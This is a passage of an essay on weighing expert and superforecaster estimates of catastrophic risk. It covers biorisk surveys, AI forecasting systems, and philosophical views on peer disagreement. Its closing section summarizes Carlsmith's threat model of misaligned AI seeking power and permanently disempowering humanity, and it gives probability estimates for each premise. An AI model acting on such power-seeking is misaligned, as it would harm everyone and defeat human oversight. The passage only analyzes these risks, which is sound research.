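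Research on biological weapons comes closer to testing forecasts of harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The survey also asked how this risk would change if large language models (LLMs) reached various abilities. If LLMs matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%, and the generalists gave similar answers.

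Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A mistake about capabilities can feed directly into an estimate of harm. Let q be the chance that someone gave to AI passing the virology test in time, and r the epidemic risk they would expect if it did not. To be consistent, they need

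0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r.

Since r can't be negative, q can't be above 20%. If r was 0.15%, q was about 11%. Someone with these numbers should raise their estimate to 1.5% if they learn that AI has passed the test.

A later survey suggests that people did not react this strongly. After August 2025, when o3's result was known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about an outbreak in 2028. The median was again 0.3%, even though the definition was broader and an outbreak could qualify through economic damage alone. Many of these people may not have taken part in the earlier study, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But it is a reason to doubt that people can predict how much a new capability will worry them. Passing the test may have seemed a weaker sign of danger once AI had done it.

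The main purpose of the later survey was to predict a trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use LLMs, some of them without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The table compares the forecasts with the results, as reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

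| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Almost everyone expected the LLMs to help, but the trial detected no benefit. Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate, although the virologists knew the laboratory work best. With groups this small, the differences could be due to chance, and the superforecasters' advantage over the experts was not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues resampled the data, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time. Ten of the 15 most accurate respondents were superforecasters, and none were virologists.

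The superforecasters had underestimated AI's test scores, but in this trial they overestimated its practical help, though they came closer than the specialists. Many steps separate a capable model from a disaster, and people who expect obstacles at each step may judge the later steps better than the first. That would support the superforecasters' low estimates of harm given AGI, but one trial with models from mid-2025 is weak evidence for this. The novices were also making a virus under supervision with all the materials provided, and an AI that could pursue its own plans would not depend on a novice's skill.

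As in the XPT, accuracy had little relation to people's risk estimates. The 15 most accurate respondents gave the 2028 outbreak a median probability of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. That difference is small relative to the spread of answers, since a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together.

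The evidence that superforecasters can judge harm from AI therefore covers only one practical step towards that harm. Some better evidence should arrive in 2030, when the next large set of XPT questions resolves. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions are about harm, including public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths and the use of nuclear weapons. The results will show whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight.

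### AI systems as forecasters

Experts can now consult AI forecasting systems. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander explains how they work. A program guides an LLM through a long research process, controlling when it searches, when it splits up the work and how it combines the results. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cited 212 sources, cost him $8 and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

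Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction platforms, and a computer generates the rest from data such as share prices and temperatures. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, the first AI system to do so.

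"Statistically indistinguishable" can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that the data are too noisy to separate them. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, which is little evidence of a difference. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so a real human advantage is more plausible there.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024. The institute compares those scores with new AI forecasts on different questions by adjusting statistically for difficulty, and it accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although teamwork and updating are part of their usual method. Some superforecasters had raised such doubts before the result. In early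 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one respondent warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

Another problem is that entrants can copy market prices. ForecastBench can show them the current price on platform questions, and the answers of GPT-4.5, an older model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026) compared the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by 11 August with the prices they were given. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better. The two that came closest were an entry from Cassi and the median of the superforecasters, so human forecasters had not clearly beaten the market either.

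Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the outdated human scores by having its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the best ten bots by about 20 points per question. By spring 2026, their lead was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer lead of 0.26 points, a difference that chance could easily explain. The four highest-ranked individual forecasters were still human. Combining all 274 bots worked far worse than combining the best ten, leaving the professionals ahead by about 12 points.

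On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament open to anyone, for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. A year earlier, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says they are now close, but that recent tournaments are not strict tests of one forecaster against another.

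All of these results concern questions that resolve soon. AI systems, like people, have no track record of forecasting extinction, and there is no useful market price for them to copy. A system searching the web would probably find the XPT medians instead, and repeating them would add nothing. If several systems use similar language models and read the same pages, their agreement may not be independent support.

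Estimates such as the chance of extinction given AGI are also conditional, and AI systems have been weak at conditional forecasts. About a year before Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted for that post thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters.

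Researchers can test AI systems on past questions, giving them only the information available at the time, and collect thousands of forecasts in days. In principle, this could provide the large numbers of low-probability forecasts that no human record contains. But a model may have read about the outcomes in training, and it is difficult to keep that knowledge out of its forecasts. Even a good score on thousands of unlikely election results, bankruptcies and earthquakes would leave open whether the skill extends to risks from AI.

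Alexander ran into this problem when he asked AI forecasting systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres were doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. People who share his concern about AI had recently put much of their money and effort into bringing about such a treaty. He had an "uh oh" moment, but decided that the systems weren't good at this kind of question. He added that AI experts had previously predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. He acknowledged that, in an essay about other people's reluctance to trust AI forecasts, he still rejects them "the first time they really challenge my worldview."

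His reasons have some merit, since no government has signed a treaty of this kind and the systems' records come mostly from questions about the next few months. But the experts' past advantage was in predicting AI's capabilities. A treaty depends on what two governments will agree to, and superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitics. Alexander could test his doubt without waiting for the treaty by asking the systems, at $8 a forecast, about a hundred smaller international agreements that governments will either sign or abandon within a year.

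## When a disagreement should change your estimate

Alexander's reluctance to accept the treaty forecasts illustrates a general problem. Forecasters can never correct your mistakes if you reject every forecast that contradicts you, but if you always defer to them, you ignore whatever you know that they don't. Philosophers have debated for more than twenty years how much a reasonable person should change their estimate when someone disagrees, mostly by studying simple cases in which two people reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

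### Treating someone as an expert

The simplest response is complete deference: if the weather forecaster gives rain a 60% chance, so do you. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, expresses this as a formula. Let P be your credences, H a claim such as "it will rain", and P′ the credences that an advisor might have. You treat the advisor as an expert if

P(H | the advisor has P′) = P′(H).

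In other words, given that the advisor's credence is p, yours is also p. This is a discount of 100%.

Deferring completely to an advisor means trusting both her information and her judgment. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes database experts, who have more information than you, from analyst experts, who are better at working out what evidence supports, and a person can be one without being the other. In Elga's example, a forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. Her judgment may be excellent, but she doesn't know about the seeding. Elga's solution is to adopt the credence she would have if she did, P′(H | X), where X is your extra information.

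Domain experts seem to be database experts, and superforecasters seem to be analyst experts. An AI researcher knows how developers train models and which safety methods have failed, while a superforecaster has practised turning mixed evidence into probabilities. If these descriptions are right, the researcher should estimate what superforecasters would say if they knew what the researcher knows, rather than simply adopt the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%. The 2023 collaboration gives a rough idea of that number, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the sceptics still ended at 0.12%. An expert who thinks the sceptics lacked crucial information needs to explain what it was and why they did not learn it in 80 hours.

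The descriptions may overstate the strengths of both groups. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the XPT questions that have resolved, so there is little evidence that superforecasters are the better analysts. Elga also thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, since you would conclude that your forecaster had gone mad if she were confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow.

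### The argument for moving at least halfway

Even partial deference may have to be large, according to the following argument:

1. Leaving aside the reasoning in dispute, the panel is at least as likely as you to be right.
2. You may not use the reasoning in dispute to downgrade the panel.
3. So you should move at least halfway to the panel's estimate.

Philosophers call someone an epistemic peer if they are as likely as you to be right. The equal weight view is that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own.

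In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen defends the independence rule, under which you have to judge how far to trust someone's opinion without relying on the reasoning behind your own. You can still consider their training, their record and whether they are sober. Without the rule, you could argue that a claim is true, that anyone who denies it is therefore wrong, and that you can ignore them. A beginner could dismiss every expert in a field this way.

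Elga's defence begins with a series of horse races. You and a friend judge who won each race, you have no reason to think either of you has better eyesight, and nobody tells you the official results. Suppose you are 70% confident that you are right whenever you disagree. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, even though you had learned only that you and your friend often disagree. Elga considers this absurd and concludes that you should have been only 50% confident each time. An expert would make the same mistake by deciding that a panel was bad at forecasting simply because its estimates were so much lower than their own.

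The equal weight view also covers people who are not equals. In Elga's full version, your confidence that you are right should match the confidence you would have had before thinking about the question, given the circumstances of the disagreement. If you already expected your friend to be wrong in 80% of the disagreements you have in hot weather, you can be 80% confident that you are right when you disagree on a hot day. If you expected a panel to be right more often than you, you should move more than halfway toward its estimate.

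The meaning of "halfway" is less clear when the disagreement is about a probability. Suppose you say 10% and the panel says 1%, and you think each number is equally likely to be the credence that the evidence supports. Your new credence is the average, 5.5%. Halfway in log-odds is 3.2%, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either scale. Sometimes equal weight even leads to a number outside the range of the two estimates. In one of Christensen's examples, you are 92% confident of something, having already allowed for possible mistakes, and you learn that a peer is 91% confident. Her agreement suggests that you made no mistake, so your confidence should rise above 92%.

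### Splitting a restaurant bill

In Christensen's best-known case, you and a friend split a restaurant bill and work out the shares in your heads. You get $43 and she gets $45. You have done this many times, and when you disagreed, a calculator showed that each of you was right equally often. That record shows you are equally reliable, and it doesn't depend on tonight's sum. You can't use your own arithmetic to dismiss her answer, because her answer gives you reason to doubt that arithmetic. So you should consider $43 and $45 about equally likely. Christensen says that even opponents of his general position usually accept this conclusion.

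Now suppose your friend says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Her record is as good as before, but it would be silly to give her answer half your confidence. Kelly (2011) argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that your knowledge of the total outweighs anything you know about her reliability. If he is right, the independence rule is too strict, because it forbids you from using your own reasoning about the bill to reject her answer.

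Elga still thinks you should give equal weight to answers that are equally likely to be right, but he argues that yours and your friend's are not when hers seems insane to you. Even before you saw the bill, you would have expected that if this happened, she had probably made the mistake. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has been wrong about half the time in past disputes of this kind, Elga thinks you should give the two answers equal weight.

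Suppose you and a friend work out your shares of a bill, and you get $43 while she gets $45, though both of you have checked repeatedly with pencil and calculator. Christensen thinks you can keep most of your confidence in your answer. Two careful people almost never disagree after so much checking, so one of them is probably drunk, joking or lying, and you can rule these out more easily for yourself than for her. The independence rule allows this reasoning because you could have worked it out before the bill arrived. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, agrees with Elga and Christensen about equal weight but finds their explanations of such cases unsatisfactory.

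An expert who puts the risk of AI extinction at 20% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.12% may each find the other's number absurd. This resembles Elga's case of mutual disbelief, except that the two sides have no earlier disputes about extinction to show who is usually wrong. They also have no figure that both accept and that rules out one of the answers, as the total on the bill does. And arguments about the coming century are not reliable enough to show that anyone who disagrees must be drunk or dishonest. So neither side can dismiss the other just because its number looks absurd.

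### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly's main objection to the equal weight view applies even when neither peer's answer is absurd. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which supports a credence of 20%, but one reaches 20% and the other 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should make equally large revisions when only one of them has misread the evidence. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but one person reaches 70% and the other 90%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 80%, and this seems to count as a reasonable credence even though both misjudged the evidence badly.

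Kelly thinks you should take other people's opinions into account even when you are right. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each of them declares it unsound. The proof is correct, but she should still become less confident, because she knows that she sometimes makes mistakes. On Kelly's "total evidence view", what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and what other people made of it, and their opinions matter less when the original evidence is stronger.

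A large number of peers can outweigh the original evidence, but only if they reached their views independently. Kelly quotes G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction that most Harvard-trained ones rejected. If a hundred students adopted a view because their teacher held it, their opinions add almost nothing to the teacher's. The same is true of forecasters who have read one another's estimates and of experts who learned about a risk from the same few essays.

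Christensen replies to Kelly that the equal weight view only covers how to respond to the disagreement itself, which is one piece of evidence. The person who misread the original evidence had other reasons to revise his opinion, so he can still be unreasonable after the compromise. Christensen also explains why you can't count your own opinion as a vote for your side. Suppose you have taken a pill that has a 50% chance of ruining your algebra without your noticing. You should distrust your answer to an algebra problem, but a bystander who knows about the pill has no reason to distrust their own. In a disagreement, a friend's answer can likewise check your reasoning in a way that your own answer can't.

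Kelly may be right about the ideal response, but his view is hard to apply. He accepts that bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning, so experts who misread the evidence will also think they are entitled to stand firm. His point about strength is easier to apply. No argument about extinction from AI is nearly as strong as a mathematical proof, so on both Kelly's view and Christensen's, an expert should give other people's opinions considerable weight.

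### When most of an outlook is in dispute

Parity is easier to establish in arithmetic than in politics. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she still thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. Elga uses the case to answer the objection that giving equal weight to both opinions would force us to give up every controversial opinion.

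An AI expert could say the same about superforecasters, who may also disagree with the expert about the speed of AI progress and whether to trust theoretical arguments. But the superforecasters could say it about the expert too, and both sides would then keep their estimates. People who followed this policy would mostly defer to those who already shared their outlook.

Christensen doubts that Ann has so little to go on. She knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments, and none of this depends on their dispute. He thinks the pressure to move falls gradually as a disagreement widens. This depends on how we word the duty to move, and he compares two versions:

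- You must move unless you have independent grounds for thinking that you are the better judge.
- You must move to the extent that you have independent grounds for thinking that the other person is as good a judge as you.

The versions differ most when independent grounds are scarce. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says he learned from Elvis, whose face appeared in his waffle, that nearly everyone is deluded. He rejects so many of your beliefs that you have almost no neutral grounds for thinking you are the better judge. The "unless" wording would require you to revise your beliefs drastically, while the "to the extent" wording lets you largely ignore him, which is why Christensen prefers it.

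The wording matters for AI extinction because neither group has a record on such distant questions. Under the "unless" wording, experts must revise their estimates because they can't show that they are better judges. Under Christensen's preferred wording, they have less reason to revise, because good records on short-term questions give only limited grounds for treating superforecasters as equals on this one. The lack of a long-term record still gives experts no reason to think that they are better. Once events have settled a related question, such as whether AI could win an Olympiad medal by 2025, either side can use the answer as independent grounds because it doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning.

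Repeated disagreement can also be evidence that someone is unreliable. Christensen illustrates this with almanacs. Suppose you know that your almanac is 98% accurate. So are 99% of the others, but the remaining 1% come from a terrible publisher and are only 1% accurate. A stranger's almanac then contradicts yours on a true-or-false question. If the almanacs' errors are independent, your confidence in your own entry should fall from 98% to 60%. If the stranger's almanac goes on to contradict yours on 16 more unrelated questions, it is almost certainly one of the terrible ones, and your confidence in the first entry should rise to more than 99.9%.

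An AI expert who disagrees with superforecasters on many points can't reason this way so easily. This reasoning works only if the points are largely unrelated and the expert already has good reason to rule out being the unreliable one. Disagreements about AI risk are closely connected, and the XPT's most and least worried participants agreed surprisingly well on short-run questions.

### Epistemic modesty

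In 2017 Gregory Lewis, a researcher on catastrophic biological risks, defended epistemic modesty, a strong form of the equal weight view. He argued that your own conviction should count for no more than any other peer's, so if 99 peers have each studied a question independently, your view should get a hundredth of the weight. Elga agrees, and compares the situation to doing a sum and finding that 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all got a different answer.

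In Lewis's main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. After a long argument, Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable. He should say 60%, and over thousands of similar trees his average error would be smaller than if he favoured either of them. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%, because the right credence can't depend on which of them you are. He says this doesn't throw away Adam's knowledge of leaves, because Adam's 80% already includes that knowledge and adding it again would count it twice.

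Lewis also suggests that people who think they know something the experts have missed should test this by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds. If the experts hardly change their estimates, the evidence is probably weaker than it seemed. The concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration did something similar when they put their arguments to the sceptics, and the result counts against them on this test. They could reply that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments in general, so their reaction shows little about the quality of these particular arguments.

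Modesty is harder to apply when it is unclear who the experts are. Lewis considers someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether a vastly more powerful explosive is possible. Most specialists in explosives would have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. You have to know some physics to see that the physicists were the better people to ask. Similarly, to choose between AI experts and superforecasters, you have to decide whether extinction is mainly a question about AI or about forecasting, which is part of what the two groups dispute.

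Modesty also gives its supporters a reason to doubt it. Weatherson (2013) points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that many philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who holds it should become less confident in it. *More hope for conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) says that views of this kind have had a largely negative reception. Lewis responds by exempting modesty from its own rule, and admits that this is inelegant.

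Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued against modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He claimed that institutions fail in predictable ways when nobody in them gains by being right, and that an outsider who understands the incentives can sometimes tell that the experts are wrong. His main example was the Bank of Japan. He believed that its monetary policy was too tight, and that its officials did not suffer personally from the resulting damage. Some economists were already saying this, so Yudkowsky was choosing between experts. An AI researcher who sides with worried colleagues against superforecasters is making a similar choice.

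Yudkowsky also suggested that modesty is popular partly because of self-doubt and anxiety about status. That might explain why people adopt it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. One reader warned against assuming that Yudkowsky was criticizing only the strong version defended by Lewis, who posts on LessWrong as Thrasymachus.

Lewis thinks finding fault with the experts is not enough, because you also have to show that you would do better. His impression is that even the most admired contrarians are wrong more often than right, though he offers no count. On AI extinction, Yudkowsky's test gives reasons to doubt both sides, because neither superforecasters nor AI experts gain anything by being right about 2100. An expert who discounts the superforecasters for this reason should discount other experts for it too.

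### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under three conditions, two rational people can't knowingly disagree. They must start with the same prior, meaning the credences they had before seeing any evidence. Each must update on private information according to the rules of probability. Their current credences must also be common knowledge, which means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

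The proof is short. Suppose that an expert's 10% and a forecaster's 1% for some event E are common knowledge, and let K be everything that is common knowledge between them. Given K, the expert might have any of several bodies of private information. In every case the expert's credence would be 10%, because otherwise the 10% would not be common knowledge. The average over all these cases is therefore also 10%, so

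P(E | K) = 10%.

The same reasoning applied to the forecaster gives P(E | K) = 1%. But the two people have the same prior, so P(E | K) must be the same for both. They can't both be rational and remain at 10% and 1%.

The people in the AI studies did not meet these conditions. The two sides in 2023 started from different assumptions about which past cases AI resembles, and they doubted each other's reasoning. XPT participants exchanged written comments, which falls far short of common knowledge. The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) describes the ideal peer as someone who is as intelligent, rational and well informed as you and shares your basic assumptions. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book by the philosopher Jonathan Matheson explains that in everyday disagreements, people share only some of their evidence, and it is unclear who is better placed to judge.

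A lasting disagreement about AI doesn't prove that anyone is irrational, or that both sides are reasonable. Having different priors is a poor reason to ignore the other side. If you might have started with the sceptics' assumptions had you worked in a different field, you need some reason to think your own are better.

### Moving in both directions

The argument for moving toward the other group's estimate applies equally to AI experts and superforecasters. If each group in the XPT had averaged the two estimates with equal weight in log-odds, the AI experts would have gone down from 3% to about 1.1%, and the superforecasters would have gone up from 0.38% to the same figure.

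If two sides agree about their relative reliability, the distances they move toward each other should add up to 100% of the gap between their estimates. If they think superforecasters deserve three times as much weight as experts, the experts should move 75% of the way and the superforecasters 25%, so that both reach 0.64%. In the 2023 project, the two groups' moves added up to only 8%. Both groups may have allowed for the other's views before the project began, so this figure alone does not show that they were stubborn. But if they had considered each other equals, they should have ended up much closer together.

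Double counting can also occur when forecasters have already adjusted for other people's views. Suppose superforecasters would say 0.1% on their own judgment but raise this to 0.4% out of respect for the experts. An expert who then moves halfway to 0.4% is deferring partly to other experts. Lewis recommends keeping one estimate based on your own judgment and another that takes everyone else's into account. Stating the first helps other people combine opinions, and you can act on the second.

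### Scott Alexander's response to the XPT

In July 2023 Alexander described trying to decide whether the XPT should change his mind. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%, far above the medians of both the superforecasters and the AI experts. The tournament bothered him because it removed his usual excuses for disagreeing with experts, such as their bad incentives or poor understanding of probability.

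He considered two theories of what it means to update. On the inside view theory, you take into account that the experts disagree with you and see what estimate your intuition now gives. If it is still 33%, that is your credence. On the outside view theory, you think about other people who reject expert opinion, such as those who believe the moon landings were faked. You wish they would defer to the experts, so it seems hypocritical not to do so yourself.

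The comparison with moon-landing deniers is weaker than it looks. They reject direct evidence of something that happened, while Alexander was rejecting forecasts about the next 78 years, which no group has shown any skill at making. Deferring to the panel is more like deferring to a professional stock picker about next year's winners than to a pilot about landing a plane. But Alexander had no track record with such forecasts either, so he had reason to trust both himself and the panel less.

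Alexander was moved most towards the inside view by an account from Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI. McCluskey had met no one in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also found that many superforecasters dismissed recent progress as hype, and that one thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. Alexander found it hard to respect an estimate based on arguments he already considered bad.

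Alexander broke the independence rule by downgrading the panel because he disagreed with its arguments about AI. Elga explicitly sets aside both your own reasoning on the disputed question and what you know of the other person's. Under the rule, Alexander could use McCluskey's observation about expertise, because anyone can check a participant's background without first deciding how dangerous AI is. But that observation came from one person who saw only part of the tournament. Another participant commented under the essay that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

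Alexander settled on 20–25%, which he said was as low as he could push his intuition. That limit is psychological and gives no reason to stop there. He joked that by refusing to move further he was following the experts and superforecasters, who had hardly moved towards each other.

On the log-odds scale, 33% is −0.71, 25% is −1.10, 20% is −1.39 and the superforecasters' 0.38% is −5.57. The table shows how far Alexander moved towards 0.38%, and where moving halfway would have put him.

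| New estimate | Share of the distance in log-odds | Share of the distance in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 25% |
| 20% | 14% | 40% |
| 16.7% | 19% | 50% |
| 4.2% | 50% | 88% |

In log-odds, he moved only 8–14% of the way from his own 33% to the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is hard to defend if he considered them anything like his equals. In percentage points, he moved 25–40% of the way, which is fairly close to giving them equal weight. Someone who thought there was a 25–40% chance that 0.38% was the right credence, and otherwise trusted their own 33%, would also arrive at 20–25%.

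## Reasons for a large discount and reasons for refusing one

Alexander stopped at 20% because he couldn't intuitively go any lower. An expert who wants to convince others needs a better reason, whether for moving most of the way to the panel's estimate or for keeping the original one. To compare the reasons people have offered, suppose an expert estimates a 10% chance of a catastrophe and the panel's median is 1%. A 50% discount would lower the expert's estimate to 3.2%.

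### People who study a danger because they fear it

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone is more likely to work on AI risk for a living. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The organisers looked for experts partly through organisations that work on such risks.

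Selection may also have happened during the tournament, when 51% of the experts dropped out but only 19% of the superforecasters did. One reader suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, since spending months on forecasting is more unusual for an academic than for a superforecaster. Researchers could test this by comparing the first forecasts of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed.

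Selection can distort a field's median even if nobody in it reasons badly. Suppose 1,000 people know equally much about a danger, and the evidence supports a probability of 1%. Their estimates follow a bell curve in log-odds centered on 1%, with about two thirds within a factor of 4.5 of the right odds. If the most worried tenth become specialists, their median estimate will be about 11%.

Selection may also have affected the panel. A good forecaster who came to believe that AI would probably kill everyone might have left forecasting to work on AI safety, which would lower the median estimate among those who remained. Some critics add that safety researchers' jobs depend on the risk being high. But AI companies' profits depend on people thinking it is low, so an argument from incentives can be used against either side.

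An expert can partly correct for selection by looking at estimates from people who know the subject but entered it for reasons other than worry. Most AI researchers fit that description, and in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues their median estimate was 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Moving from 10% to 5% is a discount of 31% towards a panel at 1%. The correction should be larger if worried researchers were more likely to answer. A similar survey in 2022 had a response rate of only 17%, so this bias could be large. The correction should be smaller for an expert who began as a sceptic and became worried through the work.

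### Pessimism about unrelated dangers

The economist Matt Clancy had to weigh the XPT's experts against its superforecasters when he estimated whether faster science would do more harm than good by making engineered pandemics possible. In Clancy (2024), *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, he gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right, especially about extinction. He bases this partly on comparing participants' views of AI with their views of natural disasters.

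Participants in the XPT estimated the probability that asteroids, volcanoes, solar flares or other natural causes would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The third of participants who were most concerned about AI gave 0.14%, and the third who were least concerned gave 0.01%. AI has no obvious effect on volcanoes, though someone could reasonably expect it to increase the danger of engineered viruses. Clancy therefore infers that one group is biased about catastrophes in general.

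He thinks the pessimists are more likely to be the biased ones. Unusually pessimistic people have a reason to study catastrophes, but he sees no reason why unusually optimistic people would enter forecasting tournaments and do well in them. Forecasters who are too optimistic also find out when their forecasts fail, while experts may never get that feedback.

The feedback is less useful than Clancy suggests, because forecasters rarely get any on probabilities as low as 0.01%. The least concerned third might have written 0.01% simply because it is a familiar way to say "almost never". The comparison divides people by their views of AI, so both groups include superforecasters and experts.

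Still, experts can use natural disasters to check themselves for pessimism. Suppose our expert gives a natural catastrophe a 0.14% chance, then studies the geological record and decides 0.07% is more reasonable. If the same pessimism affects their view of AI, they should halve the odds there too, which takes 10% to 5.3%, a discount of about 29%. An expert whose estimate for natural disasters holds up has no reason to apply a discount on this ground.

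Clancy also prefers the superforecasters because the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates. This is weak evidence if low answers were simply more common, but the differences were large. For extinction from all causes, the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' answers gave 0.4%, and the worst fifth gave 7%. Among the experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

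His last reason is the experts' track record, although he calls the evidence scant. In a project that Gary Ackerman described in 2014, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges added up to 2.75 attacks, and there was apparently one. This is very weak evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because if 2.75 had been the right expectation, there would have been a 24% chance of at most one attack.

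Clancy's 3 in 4 is a chance of being right, so it implies a smaller discount than 75%. If our expert gives a three-quarters chance that the panel's 1% is the right credence and a one-quarter chance that their own 10% is, the average is 3.25%, which is a discount of 50%.

### Long chains of argument

Sceptics also distrust the argument for extinction because it has many steps, all of which must hold. If each of six steps has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 26%. If each has a 60% chance, it is below 5%.

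Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy wrote a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, meaning AI that tries to gain and keep power in ways its developers did not intend. He gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them. Good Judgment later paid superforecasters, some of whom were also AI experts, to review the report and give their own probabilities. They first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith compares their medians with his original figures in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

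| Premise, with a deadline of 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Making such AI aligned is much harder than making misaligned AI that people still want to use | 40% | 58% |
| Misaligned AI seeks power and causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
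| It permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. Given those premises, their figures imply a 0.5% chance that the rest of the argument holds, compared with 25% for his. Their low total therefore comes from the later premises, not from doubts about AI progress or the difficulty of alignment.

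The disagreement is about whether misaligned AI could do enormous damage, whether people would fail to stop it, and whether its victory would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards the last as mostly a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. Replacing their 40% on that question with his 95% would raise the product of their probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

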